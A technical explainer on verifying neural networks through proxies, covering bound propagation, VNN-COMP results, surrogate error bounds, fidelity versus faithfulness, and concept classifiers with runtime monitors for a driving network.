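# Verifying Neural Networks Through Proxies: Concepts, Explanations and Simplified Models

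## What direct verification of a neural network proves, and where it stops

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained neural network behaves. Developers now use such networks in vehicle control, avionics and medical diagnosis, where a rare error can be fatal. A verifier is a program that takes a network and a precise statement of acceptable behaviour. It tries to prove that the network meets the statement on every input in a given set, or to find an input on which the network fails.

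Many safety studies, however, examine a stand-in for the network, such as a concept read from its internal activity, an explanation of one of its decisions, or a simpler model that imitates it. Researchers do this mostly because nobody knows how to write down some of the conditions they would want to prove about the network itself, and because the computation for such proofs can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

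### Networks, specifications and verdicts

A verifier treats a network as a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and returns another list, such as a score for each possible label. The function computes its output through layers of weighted sums, each followed by a fixed nonlinear step. That step is very often the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A function with millions of weights is far too complicated to read, but every step is ordinary arithmetic.

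A specification is a formal statement of which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines it as a pair of an input condition Φ and an output condition Ψ. The network f meets the specification if Ψ(f(x)) holds for every x that satisfies Φ. Direct verification means proving this of the network itself. The region of inputs that satisfy Φ is the input scope of the result, and the proof does not cover inputs outside it.

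A verifier either proves the property, finds a counterexample, or ends inconclusively, which *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) encodes as 1, −1 and 0. A verifier is sound if it never returns "proved" for a property that is false. It is complete if it can prove every true property of the kind it handles, given enough time. Unsoundness is more serious than incompleteness because an unsound verifier can give its user false assurance, while an incomplete one sometimes gives no answer.

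### A worked example

Suppose a specification requires that the output of the network f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) never fall below 0. Each input ranges from 0 to 1, so the input scope is the unit square.

Bound propagation, the method that takes the least computation, pushes ranges of values through the network layer by layer. Over the unit square, x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, and x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1. After the ReLUs, these ranges become 0 to 2 and 0 to 1. The worst cases for their difference are 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. Every actual output lies between these bounds, so the method is sound. But the specification requires a lower bound of 0 and the computed one is −1, so the verdict is inconclusive.

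The range is too wide because interval arithmetic treats the two ReLUs as unrelated. An output of −1 would need ReLU(x₁ + x₂) to equal 0, which happens only at the corner (0, 0), and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) to equal 1, which happens only at the corner (1, 0). No input does both. Tighter methods keep part of the connection by carrying linear expressions through the network instead of bare numbers. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Substituting that line for ReLU(x₁ − x₂) gives

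f ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = x₁/2 + 3x₂/2 − 1/2,

which is never less than −1/2 on the square. Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli (2025), in *Advancing Neural Network Verification Through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation*, place the well-known CROWN family of tools in this group. Here the linear bound halves the error and still fails to prove the specification.

Case splitting completes the proof. On the unit square, x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so ReLU(x₁ + x₂) always equals x₁ + x₂. ReLU(x₁ − x₂) switches at x₁ = x₂, which gives two cases. If x₁ is at least x₂, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) equals x₁ − x₂, and f = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂. If x₁ is less than x₂, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is zero, and f = x₁ + x₂. Both expressions stay between 0 and 2, and the output reaches both values, so the true range is 0 to 2 and the specification holds.

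The same calculation refutes a specification that caps the output at 1.9, since f(1, 1) = 2. Outputs above 1.9 come only from a small region near that corner, which covers 0.375% of the square, so 100 random test points would all miss it about 69% of the time. Testing also can't prove the true specification, f ≥ 0, because it can only fail to find a violation. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that a test checks one specific input vector, while a proof covers every input in the region.

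### What splitting costs

Most leading verifiers use a scheme called branch and bound, which computes bounds, splits the problem if the bounds are inconclusive, and repeats on each part. A tool can split on the state of a ReLU, as above, or cut the input region into smaller boxes, and the choice can affect what it proves. Cutting the unit square into a ten-by-ten grid and computing plain interval bounds on each cell proves that f ≥ −0.1. No grid of this sort proves that f ≥ 0, because along the bottom edge the interval bound always falls short of 0 by the width of a cell. One split on the right ReLU is enough to prove that f ≥ 0.

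If k ReLUs can switch within the input scope, splitting can produce up to 2ᵏ cases. For f, k is 1. The field's oldest standard benchmark, ACAS Xu, consists of 45 small networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft on a collision course. Each has 300 ReLUs, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, a 91-digit number. Good bounds make it unnecessary to check nearly all of them, since one bound can settle a whole branch. But the problem is NP-complete, as Marzari and colleagues note, and in the worst case the number of refinements grows exponentially. Complete verifiers therefore have a time limit, and in practice they too return "unknown" when it runs out.

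### How far the tools reach

Developers of verifiers have compared their tools since 2020 in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. The organisers run every tool on hardware of equal cost. Each instance pairs one network with one specification. A benchmark is a set of related instances, and the people who propose it choose the time limit for each instance. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest results. The main track had 3,373 instances, on networks with about 100 to 138 million parameters. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94%), proving the specification in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

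A year earlier, the same tool solved 2,575 of the 2,699 instances in the main track, or about 95%, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The two shares are not directly comparable, because the 2026 main track added several benchmarks previously in a secondary track and a new set chosen partly for its difficulty.

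The overall share also hides a wide spread. These are the results of α,β-CROWN on some of the 2026 benchmarks, from Ladner and colleagues:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Instances | Proved | Refuted | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ViT (small vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
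| Traffic signs (binarised networks) | 0.9–1.7 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 (image classification) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGGNet16 (image classification) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGGNet16 is by far the largest network here, but some of its specifications let only a single pixel vary, which probably leaves few ReLUs that can switch between active and inactive. The vision transformers are tiny, and their proposers had cut the number of layers and attention heads to make verification easier. They had also removed the instances that simple bounds could prove, so the share left unresolved is higher than it would be in a random sample.

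SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, shows how much verifiers depend on case splitting. It searches for counterexamples and then tries bound propagation, without any splitting. It completed 544 proofs, compared with the winner's 1,982. It proved 120 properties on a benchmark of malware classifiers, where the winner proved 121, but none on CIFAR-100, where the proposers had again filtered out the easy cases.

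Verification can time out even on networks trained to be easy to verify. For a new benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness properties of six such image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. The tool timed out on 2,994 of them (about 5%), and on 14% for the worst network.

Large language models, with billions of parameters, are well beyond this range. The closest entry in the table is safeNLP, which concerns chatbots that must disclose that they are not human and chatbots that must not give harmful medical advice. The verified networks are two-layer classifiers. Each takes as input 30 numbers that a separate language model derives from a sentence, and the proof does not cover that language model.

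### Wrong verdicts

A tool can have bugs even if its method is sound in theory. The competition's organisers don't know the correct answer for most instances, so they detect a false proof only when another tool produces a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues give one count for each tool, which combines false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples. The count was 1 for α,β-CROWN, 58 for nnenum, 94 for NeuralSAT and 955 for Agate, an early-stage tool whose developer found a bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no penalties and solved 3,108 instances. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

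Because of rounding, it can be unclear whether a verdict is wrong. In 2025 Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could violate a specification on one machine and satisfy it on another, so they scored the results twice, once with no tolerance and once with a tolerance of one millionth. With the tolerance, more counterexamples counted as valid and contradicted more proofs. Penalties rose from 55 to 437 for SobolBox, whose developer calls its proofs unsound, from 2 to 20 for CORA, from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT and from 0 to 19 for NNV. On CIFAR-100 that year, NNV returned 190 proofs for 200 instances and α,β-CROWN reported 29 counterexamples, so the two tools must have contradicted each other on at least 19 instances. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample must satisfy the specification exactly, in a fixed software environment, before it can overturn another tool's proof.

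Any such rule would miss some false proofs. On the vision transformer benchmark in 2026, a tool called ACT reported proving all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT may be better on that benchmark, though on CIFAR-100 it proved only 35 properties, while the winner proved 127. The vision transformer benchmark's proposers had removed nearly all instances with findable counterexamples, and they warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. The organisers' longer-term remedy is to require each tool to output a proof for every property it declares true.

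### Conditions that nobody can write in pixels

Even with a fast, bug-free verifier, someone would still have to write the specification. This is manageable for ACAS Xu because its five inputs describe the state of the aircraft, and an engineer can set limits on physical quantities. It is harder for a network that steers a car from camera images. The rule "When the road bends right, do not steer left" has a simple output condition, a limit on the steering angle, but its input condition is the set of all images in which the road bends right, in any light and weather and with any lane markings. No list of upper and lower limits on pixel values picks out that set. Narrow limits around one photograph allow only near-copies of it, while limits wide enough to include every right-hand bend also allow left-hand bends, straight roads and static.

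*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) makes the same point about changes in the weather, which simple equations often cannot describe. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) says that functional specifications for such models are often impractical, "if not impossible", to formulate. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) notes that people who could say exactly what a correct output is would probably not need a neural network.

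Better specification languages only partly help. VNN-LIB 2.0, which the competition adopted in 2026, allows nonlinear operations and properties that involve several networks, but it does not supply a formula for "bends right". One option is to put a learned component into the specification, but the guarantee then depends on the quality of that component, as *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* acknowledges.

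### Local robustness

Researchers have therefore mostly proved local robustness instead. A network is locally robust at an input x₀ with correct label c if it assigns c to every input within a small distance ε of x₀. For images, the distance is usually the largest change to any single pixel. Local robustness is easy to write down for any classifier, and it suits bound propagation well because it holds if the score for c minus the score for each other label has a lower bound above zero across the whole region.

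A proof of local robustness also falls short of proving safety. A network that gave every image the same label would be robust around every input whose correct label it was, but it would be useless. The regions are small as well. In the vision transformer benchmark, ε is 1/255, one step of brightness on the usual scale. The two networks in that benchmark label only about 60% of unmodified test images correctly. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) observes that designers typically want to understand all the relevant regions, not just one. A proof about a sample of test images does not cover them all. Local robustness also cannot express a requirement that compares the network's outputs on several inputs, such as the global robustness that *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) sets out to verify.

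Robustness can also be too strict a requirement. Marzari and colleagues give the example of a robot that may confuse a "yield" sign with a "stop" sign. Standard verification marks the network as not robust, but the same network can pass on the same image if the analyst treats both signs as members of one safety-critical group. The result therefore depends on which errors the analyst judges tolerable, based on knowledge of the situation. A direct proof of local robustness is sound evidence about the network but indirect evidence about safety, because robustness is itself a proxy for safety.

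### Proxies

A proxy is something people examine in place of the network or the property of interest. Local robustness is a proxy for a property. Most other proxies address one of the two obstacles above, and they serve different purposes.

Some proxies state the input condition, Φ. For example, no engineer can define a right-hand bend in pixels, but a second network trained to recognise such bends can supply the condition. Other proxies describe the network's internals. Researchers look for a pattern of activations that corresponds to a concept people can name, such as "has wheels", and state or check properties in terms of it. An explanation of a decision, such as a list of the pixels that mattered for one label, can serve as a proxy for the reasons behind that decision.

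The remaining job is to replace the network, or the sensor that feeds it, with something easier to analyse. The competition includes examples of both. One group of benchmarks covers learned database indexes, which were originally trees of networks with a switch between them. Verifiers could not handle the switch, so the proposers trained a single larger network to do the same job and submitted that. Another benchmark covers a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. In 2021 Sydney Katz and colleagues joined this network to an image generator that produces the camera view from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. The combined network has four inputs instead of one per pixel, and in 2026 nine tools solved all 60 instances.

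*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) treated certification and explanation as two separate processes that together make up trust. Work with proxies tends to merge them, because people certify the same proxy that makes the network understandable. This requires a linking assumption, a premise that lets a result about the proxy count as a result about the network. For the taxiing aircraft, the proof covers every image that the generator can produce within the stated limits, and the linking assumption is that these include the images from the real camera.

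## How a result about a proxy carries over to the network

Anyone who applies the taxiing proof to a real aircraft makes an inference with two premises and a conclusion:

1. The proxy p has property P on every input in a scope S.
2. On S, the outputs of p match those of the network f in some stated way.
3. Therefore f has P on S, or a weaker version of P.

(In the taxiing case, p is the network joined to the image generator, and f is the same network joined to the real camera.)

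The claim about p is an ordinary verification problem, usually an easy one because people choose proxies they can analyse. A verifier's proof can support it, as can a short calculation if p is simple enough. The claim that p matches f is the linking assumption. Evidence for it has to come from comparing the two, by algebra on their weights, by a bound on their largest difference, or by running both on test data. The conclusion is only as certain as the weaker premise, and it covers only the inputs that both premises cover.

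*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) turns this inference into a formal proof rule. The rule combines a proof that a simplified network meets the specification with a separate proof that, if it does, the original network does too. An independent program can check both proofs. The work is preliminary and does not yet include an evaluation.

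Often the proof covers only the claim about p. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) covers an emergency braking system in which a generative model stands in for the camera. On the grayscale version of the benchmark, the procedure resolves every cell of the state space, including the 38% that the best earlier verifier left unresolved. The evidence that the generated frames resemble real ones comes from a measurement on held-out frames, which are also from a simulator. The paper acknowledges that it has no formal guarantee relating the surrogate to the camera.

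### Five kinds of link

Linking assumptions differ in how much they let through. In order of strength:

| Link | What someone must establish | What carries over to the network |
|---|---|---|
| Exact equivalence | p(x) equals f(x) for every x in the scope | Every property of the outputs, and every counterexample |
| Sound over-approximation | The outputs that p allows at x always include f(x) | Proofs, at full strength; counterexamples may be false alarms |
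| Worst-case error bound | p(x) and f(x) differ by at most e for every x in the scope | Proofs and counterexamples, with thresholds shifted by e |
| Statistical bound | With stated confidence, p and f rarely differ by much on inputs from a stated distribution | A limit on how often f fails, but no guarantee for any single input |
| Measured agreement | p and f agreed closely on the inputs someone tried | A reason to expect similar behaviour, with no limit on the exceptions |

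The order is based on the kind of conclusion, not its usefulness. For example, a worst-case bound of 100 on an output that ranges from 0 to 2 is useless.

The example network from the previous section, f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), has an exact equivalent on the unit square. Since x₁ + x₂ is never negative there, the first ReLU has no effect, and x₁ + x₂ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) gives the same output with one ReLU fewer. The two formulas can differ outside the square. At (−1, 0), f is 0 and the shorter formula gives −1. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (2023) describes a tool that produces exact equivalents automatically, reducing the number of ReLUs by a factor of 10.6 on average and 95 in the best case. *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (2021) merges neurons that behave identically, but many networks have few of these, so exact merging shrinks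 them little. The paper therefore also offers an approximate version, which guarantees only that the smaller network is close to the original.

A sound over-approximation can produce different outputs from the original network, but it preserves every violation. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) merges neurons so that the smaller network never outputs less than the original. If the smaller network stays below a cap, so does the original. But suppose the cap is 4, and at some input the original outputs 3 and the smaller network outputs 5. The verifier then reports a false counterexample. It has to run the original network on that input to detect the error, then split some of the merged neurons back apart.

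In some applications, a surrogate's errors matter in only one direction. For example, a surrogate that estimates a vehicle's braking distance can safely overestimate it. *Overestimation learning with guarantees* (2021) trains surrogates that provably never underestimate the model they replace. Any upper limit proved for such a surrogate therefore also holds for the model, but a lower limit carries over only with a further bound on the error.

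### The transfer rule

If a worst-case error bound guarantees that |f(x) − p(x)| ≤ e for every x in S, then f is at most e below p on S. So if p(x) ≥ c for every x in S, then f(x) ≥ c − e on S as well. To prove that f ≥ 0 on S using this bound, one must therefore prove that p ≥ e on S.

Take p = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ as a surrogate for the example network on the unit square. The earlier case split gave f = 2x₂ where x₁ is at least x₂, and f = x₁ + x₂ elsewhere. Subtracting p gives the same expression in both cases:

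f − p = −|x₁ − x₂|/2.

The largest error is 0.5, at the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1). For inputs spread uniformly over the square, the mean error is 1/6. A common score for such a fit is R², which equals 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of f. Here it is 1 − (1/24)/(2/9), or about 0.81.

The surrogate p is never negative on the square, but the transfer rule lets us conclude only that f ≥ −0.5 there. The stronger statement f ≥ 0 is also true, but the result about p does not prove it.

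A different specification shows that the caution is necessary. Suppose the output must be at least 0.25 whenever x₁ = 1. On that edge p = 0.5 + 1.5x₂, which is at least 0.5, so the surrogate satisfies the specification by a margin of at least 0.25. The network outputs 2x₂, which is 0 at (1, 0) and violates the specification along an eighth of the edge. The transfer rule gives f ≥ 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 there, which matches the network's true minimum on the edge.

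Two refinements tighten these bounds. First, f − p is never positive, so p is a one-sided over-approximation of f, and its maximum of 2 is an upper bound on f without adding e. Second, e can vary across the square. Dividing the square into a ten-by-ten grid and applying the rule to each cell with that cell's largest error gives f ≥ −0.05. This works because p is large wherever the error is large, except close to the bottom edge.

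Xiang and Shao (2023) find e for real networks in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems* by building a combined network that runs f and p on the same input and subtracts one output from the other. A verifier then bounds this difference. They replaced a cruise-control network that had five layers of 20 neurons with one that had two layers of five. The largest gap in commanded acceleration was 1.0234, about half the size of the braking command in their test scenario. Computing where the cars could be over three seconds, during which the controller acts 300 times, took 1.1 seconds with the smaller network and 12.4 with the original. Finding the gap still requires analyzing the full network, but only once.

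The published formula is wrong, however, because it widens the small network's output range by only half the gap in each direction. If f always returned 1 and p always returned 0, the gap would be 1 and the widened range would run from −0.5 to 0.5, which excludes f's output. Widening by the full gap corrects the error but gives a looser bound.

A classifier's margin is its score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label. If no score differs by more than τ between a pruned network and the original, the margin can be up to 2τ smaller in the original, because the correct label's score can be τ lower and a rival's score τ higher. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) therefore certifies the original only if the pruned network's margin stays above 2τ throughout the region. If the pruned network's worst margin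 is −2τ or lower, the original is provably not robust. If the worst margin is between these two values, the result is inconclusive.

It is hard to get a small e that one can trust. *Worst-case Nonlinear Regression with Error Bounds* (2026) trains surrogates to keep their largest error small, but the guarantee holds only if an optimiser finds the true maximum of the error, and that search scales poorly with the number of inputs. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) directly tracks the difference between a pruned network and its reference. It also makes the equivalence claim depend on the network's confidence, so one proof can cover a large part of the input space.

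### Average error and worst-case error

A better average fit doesn't always give a better guarantee. Lowering p by 1/6 gives the best least-squares straight-line fit to f. R² rises from 0.81 to 0.94, and the largest error falls from 1/2 to 1/3. But the surrogate's minimum also drops to −1/6, so the guaranteed lower bound on f is still −1/6 − 1/3 = −0.5. The new surrogate also no longer overestimates f everywhere, so it no longer gives the exact upper bound of 2.

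An average can also miss the inputs that a specification is about. Under the uniform distribution, the edge x₁ = 1 has probability zero, so no score averaged over the square limits what f does there.

Measured agreement has the same weakness in practice. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained linear surrogates to imitate networks and scored them by R². On housing data, the network was trained on the middle 80% of incomes, and its surrogate scored about 0.65 on that group but 0.289 on the lowest tenth of incomes. A surrogate can also match its network closely and still lose much of the network's predictive accuracy. On medical insurance costs, the surrogate matched its network with an R² of 0.92 but scored only 0.67 on the actual costs, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for a linear model fitted directly to the data.

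Similar accuracy is even weaker evidence. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) compares pairs of networks trained on the same tasks in different orders. Their final mean accuracies were 98.6% and 98.5%, but the two networks in a pair gave different answers on 2.7% of inputs.

A statistical bound improves on these scores by limiting how common the exceptions are. *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (2020) defines a δ-surrogate as a model that is never off by more than δ, and a (δ, ε)-probabilistic surrogate as one that is off by more than δ with probability at most ε. For the example network, p is a 0.5-surrogate, and for uniform inputs it is also a (0.45, 0.01)-probabilistic surrogate. The 1% of inputs with errors above 0.45 are in the corners at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the network violates the 0.25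 specification in the corner at (1, 0).

*Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) uses a statistical link between f and p to bound the error rate of f. Whenever f gives a wrong label, either p gives the same wrong label or the two disagree. The error rate of f is therefore at most the error rate of p plus the rate of disagreement, and estimating disagreement takes only unlabelled data. For a CIFAR-10 image classifier with a test error of 5.84%, a heavily compressed surrogate gave an upper bound of about 35% at 99% confidence. The surrogate's own certified error accounted for 20 points of that and disagreement for the rest. A surrogate trained on a random subset of the data lowered the bound to 17%. Counting errors on 10,000 fresh labelled images would give a bound of roughly 6.4% for a network like this, so using a surrogate makes sense mainly where labels are scarce.

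A link between a proxy and the network can also stop holding after it is established. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) calls trust in a surrogate a "measured, perishable relationship" between a model, a task and a deployment, which retraining or a change in the data can invalidate. Retraining f invalidates every kind of link, including exact equivalence. A change in the data invalidates statistical bounds and measured agreement, but a worst-case bound still holds if the new inputs are within its scope.

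### Fidelity and faithfulness

All five links compare outputs, so they concern fidelity, which is how closely a proxy's outputs match the network's over a stated set or distribution of inputs. Faithfulness, by contrast, is how well the proxy reflects the computation that produces the network's outputs.

The literature does not use "faithfulness" and "fidelity" consistently. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) defines the faithfulness of any explanation that can simulate the model as how well it approximates the model, which is fidelity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, separate "behavioural" faithfulness, where only the outputs agree, from "explanatory" faithfulness, where the intermediate steps agree as well. Measurements can conflict even when faithfulness is used in a single sense. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega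 (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that any two of three standard criteria can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order.

Two tiny networks, A and B, from *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) show the difference. Both have hidden units that compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(2x). A returns ReLU(x) + ReLU(2x), and B returns 1.5·ReLU(x) + 0.75·ReLU(2x). Both equal 3·ReLU(x) for every x, so each is a perfect-fidelity proxy for the other. But the second unit supplies two thirds of the output in A and half of it in B. An engineer who studied B and then deleted that unit from A would expect an output of 1.5x for positive x but get x.

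Whether a safety claim needs fidelity or faithfulness depends on what the claim is about. "The commanded acceleration never exceeds this limit" is about outputs within a stated scope, so fidelity is enough, provided the link between proxy and network holds in the worst case. Fidelity is also enough for the claim that changing one input, such as an applicant's postcode, never changes the decision, because this can be checked by comparing outputs. Claims about the inside of the network need faithfulness, such as the claim that a certain component causes a dangerous behaviour, that removing the component will stop it, or that no dormant mechanism lies behind good behaviour in tests. Faithfulness does not replace fidelity, because a correct account of the main mechanism can leave out a small contribution that pushes an output over its limit.

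### Whether matching outputs are always enough

One might object that a network affects the world only through its outputs, so a proxy that matches all of them should settle every question of safety. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) finds a stronger claim among the assumptions behind tests of explanations, namely that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Programs A and B are a counterexample to this stronger claim but not to the objection, because someone who raises the objection can accept that the programs differ and deny that the difference matters.

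For a claim about outputs, the objection is correct if nobody alters the network and the link covers every input the network will ever receive. Few links cover that many inputs. For inputs outside the link's scope, the network's behavior depends on how it computes its outputs. The shortened formula, for example, equals f on the square but not at (−1, 0).

Engineers also alter networks, by pruning them, rounding their weights or training them further, and two networks with the same outputs can differ in how well they withstand small changes to their weights. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out all the optimal solutions a two-layer linear network can have for a given task. They found that the hidden activity is almost arbitrary, and in one solution they arranged it in the shape of an elephant without changing the outputs on the training data. Requiring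 robustness to noise in the weights narrowed the possibilities, but requiring robustness to noise in the inputs did not. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) compares networks that draw a symmetrical skull. Changes to the weights reveal that one network's internal structure reflects the symmetry, while a conventionally trained network draws the two halves through separate, tangled pathways.

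Output evidence can be useless for testing claims about the computation itself. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) constructs two networks, one with feedback loops and one without, whose outputs follow identical probabilities at a chosen delay. Setting the input and reading the output at that delay cannot distinguish the two, however many trials are run. Recording a single interior unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

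Similar differences appear in trained language models. Two models whose training differed only in the random seed solved the same task with 99% and 97% accuracy. Replacing the output of a single attention head, a component that moves information between words, was enough to switch one model's answer more than 90% of the time, while the other model required replacing the outputs of five heads.

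## Learned classifiers used to state the input condition

To verify that a neural network obeys the rule "When the road bends right, do not steer left", Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, trained a second, much smaller network to recognise right-hand bends. They tried the method on a network that Audi developed as a standby for a car's main perception system. It takes a camera image and outputs the next waypoint and orientation for the car to follow.

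### A classifier on the late layers

People first label a set of images by whether the road bends strongly to the right. Each image then goes through the Audi network up to a layer l near the output. The activations at that layer and the image's label form one training example for a small classifier h, which learns to output 1 for strong right bends and 0 otherwise. Cheng and colleagues call h an input property characterizer. It is a kind of probe, a small classifier that detects a concept from a network's activations.

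The engineer also writes a risk condition ψ, a set of linear inequalities on the network's outputs that describes steering far to the left. A solver then searches for activations at layer l that make h output 1 and that the remaining layers map to an output satisfying ψ. If none exist, the network never steers far left when h detects a right bend.

Starting at layer l keeps the problem small because the solver analyses only h and the last few layers of a network that may have millions of neurons.

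### The two soundness lemmas

The method assumes that h generalises perfectly, meaning that for every possible image, h outputs 1 exactly when the road bends right. Lemma 1 then lets the solver search over all vectors that layer l could hold. If no vector both makes h output 1 and leads to a risky output, the network obeys the rule. This follows because every image of a right bend produces a vector at layer l on which h outputs 1. If the network steered far left on such an image, that vector would be a solution, but the solver has shown that none exists.

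This argument needs only half of the assumption, that h never misses a right bend. If h also outputs 1 on some straight roads, the solver has to rule out more vectors than necessary, which makes a proof harder to find but still valid. If the proof fails, the property may still hold, because the vector the solver finds may not correspond to any image.

Lemma 2 replaces the set of all vectors with a smaller set S, which must contain the activations from every possible input. Bound propagation from the pixels can compute such a set, but the result is often too large to be useful. Cheng and colleagues add that verification over all possible pixel values always finds counterexamples that experts reject, such as images without texture.

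A made-up network shows why the choice of S matters. Suppose layer l has two neurons with activations a and b, and the steering output is 2a − b. Negative outputs steer left, and anything below −0.2 counts as far left. The characterizer outputs 1 when a is at least 0.3. If a and b can be any numbers, then a = 0.3 and b = 100 satisfy the characterizer but give an output of −99.4, so Lemma 1 cannot rule out steering far left.

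### A polyhedron and a monitor

Cheng and colleagues therefore build a smaller set from the training data. They run the training images through the network and record the lowest and highest value of each neuron at layer l. These limits form a box, which was often too loose, so in some cases they also record the lowest and highest difference between neighbouring neurons. Together the limits define a polyhedron, a flat-sided region that contains the activations from all the training images.

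In the made-up network, suppose a ranged from −0.1 to 0.6 in training and b from 0 to 0.9. The box contains the point a = 0.3, b = 0.9, where the output is −0.3, so the proof still fails. Now suppose b also never exceeded a by more than 0.3. The output equals a − (b − a), so whenever a is at least 0.3, the output is at least 0.3 − 0.3 = 0. The solver can now prove that the network never steers far left on a detected right bend, but not that it never steers straight ahead, because a = 0.3 and b = 0.6 gives an output of exactly 0.

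The polyhedron does not meet the requirement of Lemma 2, since a new image can produce activations outside it. The proof therefore applies only when the activations stay inside it. During driving, a monitor checks this condition on every frame and raises a warning when it fails. A frame with a = 0.3 and b = 0.9 would trigger the warning, because the difference of 0.6 is above the recorded maximum. Engineers call this assume-guarantee reasoning, in which they prove a property under an assumption and check the assumption separately.

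*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) explains that if the stored set covers everything seen in training, any pattern the monitor reports as new did not occur in training. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes a more lenient setting that tolerates out-of-range values in up to two neurons. This should reduce the number of warnings, but the proof does not cover the out-of-range frames that the monitor then lets through.

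However, the monitor does not check the characterizer. Suppose a right bend produces a = 0 and b = 0.3. These values are inside the polyhedron, so the monitor gives no warning. The characterizer outputs 0, so the proof does not apply, and the network steers far left with an output of −0.3.

### Results on the Audi network

The training data came from a stretch of the A9 motorway in Germany and covered different weather and lanes. Cheng and colleagues conditionally proved that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests steering straight ahead on such roads. They suspect a limitation of the network itself, but the proof may also have failed because the polyhedron contains activations that no real image produces. They call the evaluation preliminary and do not report how accurate the characterizer was on new images or how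 often the monitor raised warnings.

They could not train a useful characterizer for some concepts. A classifier for detecting vehicles in adjacent lanes, for example, did about as well as random guessing. They explain this with the information bottleneck theory, according to which a network that turns a large input into a small output gradually discards whatever is irrelevant to that output. If neighbouring traffic does not affect the waypoint, the late layers may contain no information about that traffic.

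This gap is a problem because a safety engineer would want to check rules like "do not move left when there is a car on the left". If the explanation is correct, the characterizer's failure is a warning that the network ignores those cars. Cheng and colleagues suggest looking for a counterexample by collecting more data or perturbing images adversarially. An earlier layer might still contain information about the cars, but using it would give the solver more of the network to analyse.

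### Frames that the classifier misses

Real characterizers make mistakes. Cheng and colleagues divide all frames into four cases and give each a probability:

| | Road bends right | Road does not bend right |
|---|---|---|
| Characterizer outputs 1 | α | β |
| Characterizer outputs 0 | γ | 1 − α − β − γ |

The proof covers the top row. Frames in the bottom right cell cannot break the rule, because it does not apply to them. The remaining cell, which has probability γ, contains the right bends that the characterizer misses. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the correctness claim holds with probability 1 − γ, provided the network steers safely on any such bends in the training data. An engineer can check this by running the network on those images.

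Suppose 10% of frames show a right bend and the characterizer misses 3% of those frames. Then α is 9.7% and γ is 0.3%, so the guarantee is 99.7%. That figure includes the 90% of frames without a right bend, where the network cannot break the rule, so it overstates safety on right bends. The relevant figure for safety is γ/(α + γ), the share of right-bend frames that the proof does not cover, which is 3%.

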